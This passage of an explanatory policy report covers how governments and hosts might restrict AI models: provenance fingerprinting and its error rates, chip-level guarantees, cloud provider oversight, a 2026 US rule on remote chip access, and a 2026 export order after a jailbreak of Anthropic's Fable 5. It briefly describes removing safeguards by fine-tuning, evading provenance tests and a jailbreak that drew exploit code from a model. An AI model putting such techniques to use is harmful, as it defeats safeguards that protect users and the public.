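PCS could not handle the compressed models, so its figures come from 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs. Methods based on weights also tended to miss related models when someone had removed parts of a model and retrained the rest. Methods based on internal activity often matched unrelated models, because models trained separately on similar data come to represent it in similar ways. A higher cut-off would have reduced these false matches but not solved the problem. Even after Tang and colleagues corrected a bias in REEF's score, one Qwen model scored as more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

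TrFP's perfect score is encouraging, but a system that checks many models needs a very low error rate. If the 672 pairs had been independent, finding no false matches would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. They weren't independent, so the rate could be higher. At a rate of 0.4%, a host that compared each uploaded model with 50 banned ones would have a 1 − 0.996^50, or about 18%, chance of wrongly blocking a harmless upload. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) measured this effect. With 50 reference models, REEF correctly cleared only about one in ten harmless models, while the paper's own method kept both precision and recall above 97%. On an allowlist that admits derivatives, a false match would let in an unapproved model.

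Fingerprints can also fail on models whose safety training has been broken, which are among the models a ban would target. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal pattern that makes it refuse harmful requests. The pattern survived fine-tuning, merging and compression, but the method was vulnerable to attacks that break safety training.

#### Testing behaviour

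A host that can't see inside a model can still send it questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave two models the same random prompts, chosen so that the next token was hard to predict, and measured how often they agreed:

μ = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts.

The test also compared the suspected derivative with control models that were not its parents. It classified the model as a derivative only if its agreement with the suspected parent was significantly higher than with every control model.

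Researchers ran the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parent–child links it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real links (its recall). When they named one suspected parent in advance, precision came close to 100% and recall stayed about the same. If the test were used to enforce a ban on a single model, it would rarely flag an unrelated model but would miss 10–20% of derivatives.

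Using more prompts helped the test find weaker links, but some of these were similarities between models with no shared ancestry, so precision fell. The choice of control models mattered even more. With only four, chosen at random, precision dropped to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied one.

The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, and K3.1 Pro has 700 times as many. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin, though a person evading a ban has every reason to hide it. They acknowledged that someone who knew about the test could add noise to a model's answers or alter them deliberately, and left this problem to later work.

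### What phones and consoles have that servers lack

Phone and console makers have enforced allowlists on millions of devices for years. An iPhone checks Apple's signature on its system software as it starts, and runs only apps that carry an accepted signature. Apple designs the device and the operating system, runs the main app store and can withdraw a developer's permission to distribute apps. Since 2024, European law has required Apple to allow other app stores in the EU, but Apple still checks and signs the apps they offer. Console makers have similar control over games.

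Customers accept this because the device is useful as sold and few of them need administrator rights, and developers accept it because the store brings them customers. Hobbyists have broken the protection on many phones and consoles, but a maker that wants most people to buy games can tolerate a few who don't. A government worried that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack would care much more about the few who got around the check.

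Companies buy servers to run software they choose, and the owner has full control over the machine. The processor, GPU, operating system and serving software often come from different suppliers, none of which can impose a list of approved models on the others. Customers who disliked one supplier's list could buy from another.

A phone's allowlist covers programs rather than models. Apps on Apple's store let users download open-weight models and run them on the phone. The weights are data, and Apple has approved only the app that reads them. A server chip multiplies numbers and likewise has no built-in way to identify the file they came from. To block unapproved models, the chip would have to run only approved programs that check which models they load. This would also affect scientists, banks and film studios that use the same chips for other work.

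GPUs already have part of what a machine would need to run only approved models. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 GPU checks the signature on its firmware, the software built into the chip, when it starts up. The chip won't run unapproved firmware, but it will run any model.

### Chips that enforce rules

The most developed proposal for extending this control is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which all the chip's data and instructions must pass through. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

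The guarantee processor could enforce rules about what the chip does. The chip's owner alone, a group of governments or someone in between could set those rules. Owners might have to install an update about every three months to keep the chip working, so the rule-makers could withdraw permission by withholding the update. In an agreement between states, several governments would have to sign each change, so no single government could impose its own rules.

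The main proposal for controlling models is to confine them to approved hardware. A model trained on FlexHEG chips could leave them only in encrypted form, and only approved FlexHEG devices could decrypt it. This would extend the protected runtimes described earlier and, like them, would not restrict weights that are already public. For other workloads, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a current licence for computations with particular technical features, such as those above a certain size. A size threshold could stop an unlicensed user from running K3.1 Pro on a large cluster, but it would apply to any computation that large, whatever the model.

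Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the system could govern only the most computationally demanding AI, because some computing power would always remain outside it. The guarantee processor also can't detect a user's purpose. Searching a program for security flaws may involve the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

None of this was close to deployment in 2026. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and placed FlexHEG and built-in off-switches in the category "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. The main constraint is time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which counts the calculations a chip performs, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. If work had begun in April 2026, when the paper appeared, widespread use would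 come between late 2031 and spring 2034. Chip space is unlikely to be the obstacle. One off-switch design uses blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 of these blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

Asad and Grunseid ran a protected model on eight GPUs, so Ansari is too pessimistic in repeating an earlier statement that confidential computing doesn't support work spread over several GPUs. Training a frontier model can take thousands, though, and their result doesn't show that confidential computing works at that scale.

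### The case for governing hardware instead of weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that governments should leave weights open and put the controls in the hardware. Weights are files that anyone can copy, like the encryption software whose export the US government failed to stop in the 1990s. Restricting weights also leaves much of the danger in place, because Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its fine-tuning service, as well as from an open model. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that a few companies make. Gomes adds that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards places with less oversight.

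The paper doesn't propose an allowlist of models. It suggests three rules to start with:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models run only as registered copies on attested hardware, so that nobody can duplicate them without permission.
3. Chips report their compliance at regular intervals, and lose some of their capabilities if they fail to do so.

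For machines without a network connection, Gomes proposes licences that the chip checks locally and the owner renews periodically. Gomes argues that overly detailed rules would drive users to uncontrolled hardware, and a list of every permitted model would be an extreme case of such rules.

The rule on training records is too weak to address the danger Gomes stresses most, the removal of safeguards. The paper criticises the EU's AI Act because removing them takes too little computation to reach the Act's thresholds. A record of large training runs has the same gap, since fine-tuning on ten examples would fall far below any practical limit. Lowering the limit enough to catch it would mean recording almost all fine-tuning.

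Requiring copies of the most capable models to be registered conflicts with leaving their weights open. Someone who has downloaded K3.1 Pro can copy the file as often as they like, and an older server will run each copy without registration. A new chip could enforce the requirement only if it recognised the model, which is difficult for the reasons described above. The requirement could work for a model released only in encrypted form, but most people wouldn't call that model open-weight.

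Gomes accepts that older chips would stay in use for years and compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals. Those policies worked even though old equipment remained in use, because the harm depended on the total amount released. The comparison holds for risks that grow with total computing power, such as a state running AI on a very large scale. It is much weaker for misuse by one group, which needs only a single uncontrolled server. The sixteen H200 chips that a Hugging Face user ran K3 on would be enough, and they have no guarantee processor. The three rules would also have little effect on small models running on consumer hardware.

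The strongest argument for chips that need renewable licences concerns smuggling. US prosecutors said in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and export controls have no further effect once a chip has crossed the border. A chip that needed a new licence every few months would stop working properly without one, wherever it was. But whoever issues the licences could also cut off a political opponent or a commercial rival. Gomes acknowledges this and proposes that several parties approve each shutdown, independent auditors inspect the records, and the rules lapse unless renewed. Governments would have to agree on these safeguards before they could rely on the chips, and reaching agreement could take as long as building the chips.

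## What cloud providers can see, and whom they must refuse

Chips that enforce rules on their owners are years away, but cloud providers, which rent out AI chips, can already cut off a customer. Heim and colleagues propose that governments use this power. Cloud providers have a similar legal duty to detect and report child sexual abuse material. The proposal covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and would mainly affect customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. It gives cloud providers four roles.

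| Capacity | What the provider does | How feasible the paper judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects buildings, firmware and networks so that nobody steals weights or data | Adequate against opportunistic attackers, not against persistent experts with money |
| Record keeping | Stores who used which hardware, and how much | Highly feasible, because providers already do it for billing |
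| Verification | Checks the customer's identity, the type of work and the amount of computing | Likely feasible for large customers, but not for details such as the training data |
| Enforcement | Limits or ends the service | Highly feasible for a whole account; not possible for a particular model unless the provider sees the customer's code or data |

The paper illustrates verification with a hypothetical rule that developers must notify the government before they train a model above a certain size. A customer rents enough chips for such a run but says it is training several smaller models. The provider checks this claim against its data on the customer's hardware use and flags any mismatch for investigation. Heim and colleagues think spot checks may be enough for less risky work, while riskier work may need continuous monitoring. They also want all providers to report in the same way, because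 a developer could otherwise split its work among several to avoid the rules.

A provider that finds a violation can slow the customer's access, stop one workload, or hold it until the customer has the right approval, instead of closing the account. Banks hold suspicious payments in much the same way. The provider can also act on a police tip without having detected anything itself.

The main difficulty with a hosting ban is enforcement. A cloud provider can easily refuse a customer, but it usually can't tell which model is running on a machine that it only rents out.

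### What the provider sees in each kind of service

Heim and colleagues describe how cloud providers and their customers divide responsibility. The provider is responsible for the building, hardware and network, and the customer for the parts of the system it controls. The boundary depends on the service, and it largely determines what the provider knows about the model.

| Service | What the provider knows in the ordinary course of business | How it could identify the model | Can it refuse a single model? |
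|---|---|---|---|
| Managed catalogue | Customer, model, version, number of requests | It already knows | Yes, by removing the model |
| Endpoint running the customer's own weights | Customer, chips used, size and layout of the uploaded model | By checking the uploaded files | Yes, if it checks uploads |
| Rented virtual machine | Customer, chips, hours, power, volume of network traffic | By reading the machine's disk or memory | Only if it looks inside |
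| Bare server | Customer, server, power, volume of network traffic | By asking the customer or taking the server back | Hardly; it can end the rental |

A provider with a managed catalogue needs no detector, because it loaded the models itself.

Some providers let customers upload their own weights and serve them from an endpoint, an address to which the customer's programs send requests. The provider's software has to load the weights, so it could also hash the file or compare the weights with known fingerprints. The accompanying settings file alone would reveal a good deal, because it lists the number and size of the layers. Few public models have 2.8 trillion parameters, so a renamed copy of K3.1 Pro would stand out. An 8-billion-parameter model with its safeguards removed would have the same layout as many harmless models, so its settings file would not distinguish it from them.

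On a rented virtual machine, the software that divides the physical computer among customers could in principle read each customer's memory. Customers expect it not to, and Heim and colleagues want to preserve the industry's norms on confidential data. A bare-metal server has no such software and the customer installs the operating system, so the provider can see only what it can measure from outside.

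Outside measurements are good for telling training from inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while inference rises and falls with the number of requests. These measurements would help enforce a rule on large training runs, but they are of little use for enforcing a ban on one published model, because running the banned model and running a permitted one are both inference.

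Providers also can't tell the Chinese model K3 from the American model Muse Spark Open by memory use alone. K3's weights take up about 1.64 TB, and Muse Spark Open's take up 1.63 TB when stored at 16 bits.

### How protected hardware hides a forbidden model

Confidential computing stops a machine's operator from copying a developer's weights, but it also stops the operator from finding out what its customer is running. The hardware cannot distinguish a host trying to steal a model from one trying to obey a ban. A customer can load K3.1 Pro from an encrypted disk into a protected virtual machine, and the provider will see busy chips, a power reading and encrypted traffic.

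Remote attestation could let the provider learn some of what a protected machine hides. The provider could refuse to run the machine until it received signed evidence of the software inside. But this evidence normally identifies the program that serves the model, and the weights may be loaded later as data. The same approved program could then load either K3.1 Pro or Muse Spark Open without changing the measurement. For the provider to tell which model was loaded, the program would also have to hash the weights before loading them and add the hash to the evidence.

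Checking a model's hash would be enough to enforce an allowlist but not a ban, since an altered copy of a banned model has a different hash. Heim and colleagues hope that, with more research, customers will be able to prove more specific facts about their work, such as whether they ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else.

The customer must agree to all of this. If the evidence were optional, anyone with a forbidden model would decline to supply it, but requiring it from every customer would impose an allowlist on the whole data centre. Providers also have a commercial reason not to ask. Google and Microsoft rent out protected servers because some customers don't want the host to see their work.

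### False alarms among a million workloads

Suppose a provider could examine every workload with a detector that catches 99% of forbidden workloads (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. The provider runs a million workloads, of which 100 are forbidden.

- Forbidden workloads flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Permitted workloads flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are correct: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

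The detector misses only one forbidden workload, but about 99 of every 100 alarms concern a customer who has done nothing wrong. Permitted workloads outnumber forbidden ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are violations.

If the provider cut off every flagged customer automatically, it would interrupt 9,999 lawful workloads. Having a person review each alarm for an hour would take about 10,100 hours, or roughly five years of one person's work. The reviewer would also need to see the customer's model to decide, which raises the problem of access again.

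The provider can improve the result either by lowering the rate of false alarms or by running the detector only where violations are more common.

| Workloads checked | Forbidden among them | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |

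The second row requires a detector that wrongly flags only one in 10,000 permitted workloads. No published method has been shown to be that accurate. Even the fingerprint that made no false matches in 672 pairs could have an actual false-match rate of 0.4%, which would mean about 4,000 false alarms here.

The third row shows one advantage of the paper's focus on a few very large customers. It assumes that all 100 forbidden workloads are among the 10,000 largest and that the provider ignores the rest. The assumption is reasonable for training frontier models, but it fails for the small models that people use to make abusive images, which would be among the 990,000 unchecked workloads.

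A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would reduce the 10,098 alarms in the original example to 98 correct ones and about 100 false ones. But two detectors that use the same power and billing data would tend to make the same mistakes.

### From checking identity to requiring a licence

A provider that can't see the model can still ask who is renting the machine. Banks must verify their customers' identities under know-your-customer rules, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim discussed a similar scheme for AI computing in 2023. In October of that year, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. The department published a draft rule in January 2024. Heim and colleagues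 wanted the requirements to also cover American customers who used more than a certain amount of computing, because a dangerous model could come from inside the country too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

Under that scheme, the provider would mainly have identified its customers and reported on them. The next US measure barred providers from serving some customers without a licence.

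It grew out of a gap in chip export controls. The United States had restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and an October 2023 rule also covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), that rule did not expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies appeared free to rent abroad the chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He also said Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

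### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, moved to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order on terminology.

A company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies a large amount of computing power. The same rule applies to moving them between foreign countries or transferring them within one. A restricted company is one whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

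The licence requirement depends on the customer, not the model. A German manufacturer can rent a thousand chips in Frankfurt to run K3.1 Pro for its own staff without triggering it, but Moonshot AI, which made the model, would trigger it by renting the same chips.

#### How much computing is too much

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, the bureau's measure of a chip's power:

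TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch.

*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm WilmerHale, calls this threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Whether the threshold is low depends on what the customer wants to do.

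A limit of 12 million TPP is tight for training. The 2023 executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. Chips totalling 12 million TPP have a theoretical top speed of 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take a little over four years, and real training runs never reach it.

The limit still allows a lot of inference. K3 ran on sixteen H200s, so 750 of these chips could hold 46 copies of the model. A Chinese company could serve many users from one foreign data centre without anyone needing a licence under the new section.

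The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres, which pool their resources over a network. According to WilmerHale, the bureau adds up the access that all restricted companies receive there, so three Chinese start-ups that each rented 300 chips at the same site would together exceed the threshold. Ten separate sites with 700 chips each appear to stay below it as long as they don't operate as one. That arrangement would be awkward for training a large model, because current methods require the chips to be in one place, according to Heim and colleagues. It would suit inference much better, since each site could answer requests by itself.

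#### Whose customers count

The licence requirement also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts to serve restricted companies above the threshold, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale points out that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because the bureau sees a higher risk there that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud provider could therefore send chips to its own site in Malaysia without that licence, but would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese customer there.

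Indirect customers count too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites the bureau's explanation that computing is "for" a restricted company when an unrestricted customer uses it to train models for that company or to supply models to it. A chip exporter may therefore have to learn about the data centre, its customers and their customers. The data centre must also say whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. Control is harder to trace than ownership because it may rest on a contract or a family tie that doesn't appear in a share register.

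An exporter can't avoid the duty by not asking. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. If a data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customer checks, the exporter must resolve that warning sign, or the bureau presumes that the exporter knew. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers the right to such information.

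#### The exception for recommender systems

The main exception covers computing that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The bureau considers these less of a security threat. Its definition, as WilmerHale reports it, covers tools that only sort or recommend commercial items. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exporter must report the arrangement to the bureau.

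This is the only part of the rule that depends on what the customer runs, so it faces the same difficulty as a ban on a model. An operator that rents out bare servers can see that a Chinese retailer is using 2,000 chips for inference. It can't easily see whether the chips only rank shoes or also run a language model to write the shoes' descriptions, which would end the exemption. The operator will have to rely on the customer's word, write a right to audit into the contract, or offer a service in which it runs the software itself.

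#### Services that were already running

Data centres that already provided "significant" computing to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". In guidance published on 1 December, the bureau gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Feng's report for the US broadcaster VOA. The bureau decides applications case by case, so refusal isn't automatic.

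The threat of future restrictions gives the bureau the most leverage over operators that want to buy more American chips. A data centre that already has all the chips it needs would lose less, at least until its hardware aged. Lawyers have also found the provision unclear. WilmerHale notes that the bureau did not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer is unsure which arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

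The bureau regards some of these services as already illegal. It says the 2023 rule applied whenever a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing. If the operator of a site with 10,000 H100s rented 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, it now needs a licence. If it rented 6,000, it may have been in violation for as long as three years, and the bureau advises companies in that position to report themselves. The National Law Review mocks this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

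### Doubts about legal authority

The bureau used to hold that providing computing capacity did not fall under the export regulations, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user, according to earlier guidance quoted by WilmerHale. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over foreign adversaries' remote access to AI chips through the cloud. The bill won some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

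The bureau issued its rule anyway. It calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls, since companies that can't buy the chips shouldn't be able to rent them. The objection is that the bureau would hardly have asked Congress for a power it already had. The counter-argument is that the rule regulates what happens to exported chips, which is the bureau's usual business, and affects the cloud service only through them. This argument is stronger for new shipments than for a data centre that imported its chips years ago and has just signed a new customer. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether the law supports every part of the rule.

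The export rule also leaves a gap. As WilmerHale describes it, the rule covers hardware sent to foreign countries, so a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia seems to fall outside it. Congress could close that gap by regulating remote access.

The interim rule restricts renting the machines that train and run AI models. It already binds companies, though the bureau is collecting comments until 19 January 2027. It also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights.

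### Reported delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

The first reported effects are on two Chinese developers. According to Feng, Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. Zhipu had planned to release it that month, and an unnamed source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot AI's operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all access to computing abroad.

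This is weak evidence that the rule works. The rule had been in force for a week when Reuters published its report, and existing services could apply for licences until February, so it can't fully explain why a model due in November was late. Some data centres may have stopped serving Chinese customers early, but neither source is reported to have said so. The forecast for Moonshot is a worst case, since the company can still rent below the threshold and its hosts can apply for licences.

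When the rule arrived, American companies had also begun to block Chinese developers from distilling their models. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted such efforts and attributed them to several developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that K3's improvements came from distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would have an effect sooner than limits on rented computing, because they affect the later stage of training that produces intermediate releases. Limits on rented computing would mostly affect the large initial training runs behind flagship models.

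The two companies also differ in how much they depend on foreign data centres. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and the Chinese technology company Alibaba rely on them more heavily. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. If Triolo is right, Moonshot's release schedule over the next year will be a better indication of the rule's effect than Zhipu's.

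### Conditions set by the developer

Private companies can also restrict hosting by contract. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could write AI safety conditions into their terms of service, beyond what the law requires. Developers of open-weight models have also set conditions for hosts. Moonshot AI requires large hosting firms to sign a separate agreement before they offer K3.1 Pro as a service. Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) reportedly goes further in its licence for GLM-5.3, which requires a review before the largest cloud companies may host the model.

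A licence condition of this kind gives a Chinese developer some say over which American clouds carry its model, but it is a weaker tool than the November rule, which gives the American government a say over which clouds the developer can rent. The developer can check public catalogues to see which companies offer its model, and a large company with a reputation and a legal department is likely to comply. But the developer cannot see when customers load the weights onto rented machines themselves. If a host ignored the licence, the developer could not switch the model off and would have to sue.

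## Government orders to withhold a model

In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

### The order to Anthropic

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with added classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for and block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made the classifiers block many harmless requests to miss fewer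 harmful ones.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the letter's terms, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary or say when it would end.

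In export law, a foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The letter therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in Boston, and apparently also an American on holiday in Paris because of his location. To keep serving everyone else, Anthropic would have had to establish each user's nationality and location. An internet address shows roughly where someone is but not their citizenship, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers that evening.

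### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, but officials and their allies later gave some. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's summary of an account by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives a similar version from the administration, in which Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic did not respond seriously.

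Anthropic replied on the day of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

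By 30 June Anthropic was saying that Fable had, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. But when Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

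Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. If the results are right, the order kept Fable's users from a capability they could get from a Chinese model the same day. The tests don't address Sacks's other complaint, that Anthropic had refused an earlier request. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether his department had first asked Anthropic to fix the fault voluntarily, and whether it had tested other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

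### What changed before the order ended

On 26 June, a letter from Lutnick replaced the ban on Mythos 5 with a list of approved organisations. Anthropic could give the model to those organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US organisations and government agencies, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Lutnick could change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

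Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also interrupted more ordinary coding and debugging, and passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic had made several promises to the government too:

- early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, with time to test their safeguards
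- rapid notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a voluntary security standard for the industry

The government probably valued the promises more than the classifier. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Lutnick described the outcome in broader terms than a repair, writing on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

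Anthropic did not regain control of every decision when the licence requirement ended. It said it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5, and Slaughter and May noted that organisations outside the United States still faced restrictions on the model.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

No court has ruled on this question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No ruling therefore prevents Commerce from sending the same kind of letter to another developer.

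The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that wrote November's rule on rented chips, can confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need. The bureau had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

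Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the letter does not match the section of the export regulations it cites. That section covers military-intelligence uses and users in a specific group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick restricted access for every foreign person in the world. He also relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public.

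Even if the procedure behind a letter is sound, there must be an export for it to regulate. Rozenshtein considers three things Anthropic might have exported: the model's weights, the content of its answers, and access to the running model.

#### Weights

The weights are the easiest to fit within export law because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work directly with the weights, possibly including researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak. The part of the order with the firmest legal basis therefore had little to do with Fable's public users.

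#### Access to the model

For a foreign customer in the United States, Commerce would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. When a French engineer in Boston receives an answer from Fable, the dispute is whether that answer releases the technology inside Fable.

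In a 2016 rule, the bureau wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a "release", and that theoretical or potential access is not one because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The bureau's former view that cloud computing fell outside the export regulations also weakens Commerce's position.

The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. The deemed-export rule covers the release of source code, which programmers write and people can read, but excludes object code, which computers run and people generally can't read. An engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, though this is slow and difficult. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that if sharing object code does not count as a release despite this possibility, access to a model should not count as one just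 because someone could copy the model through its answers.

Commerce's best counterargument is distillation: a rival laboratory that trains on Fable's answers gains much of the model's capability without receiving its weights. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this risk because it has itself complained about Chinese developers.

This argument is stronger as policy than as law. A model distilled from Fable has different weights, so the rival has reproduced Fable's abilities without receiving its technology in the usual sense. Distillation also takes far more queries than an ordinary customer sends. The argument could justify a cap on queries or a ban on particular laboratories, but it is a poor reason to block someone like a nurse in Toronto.

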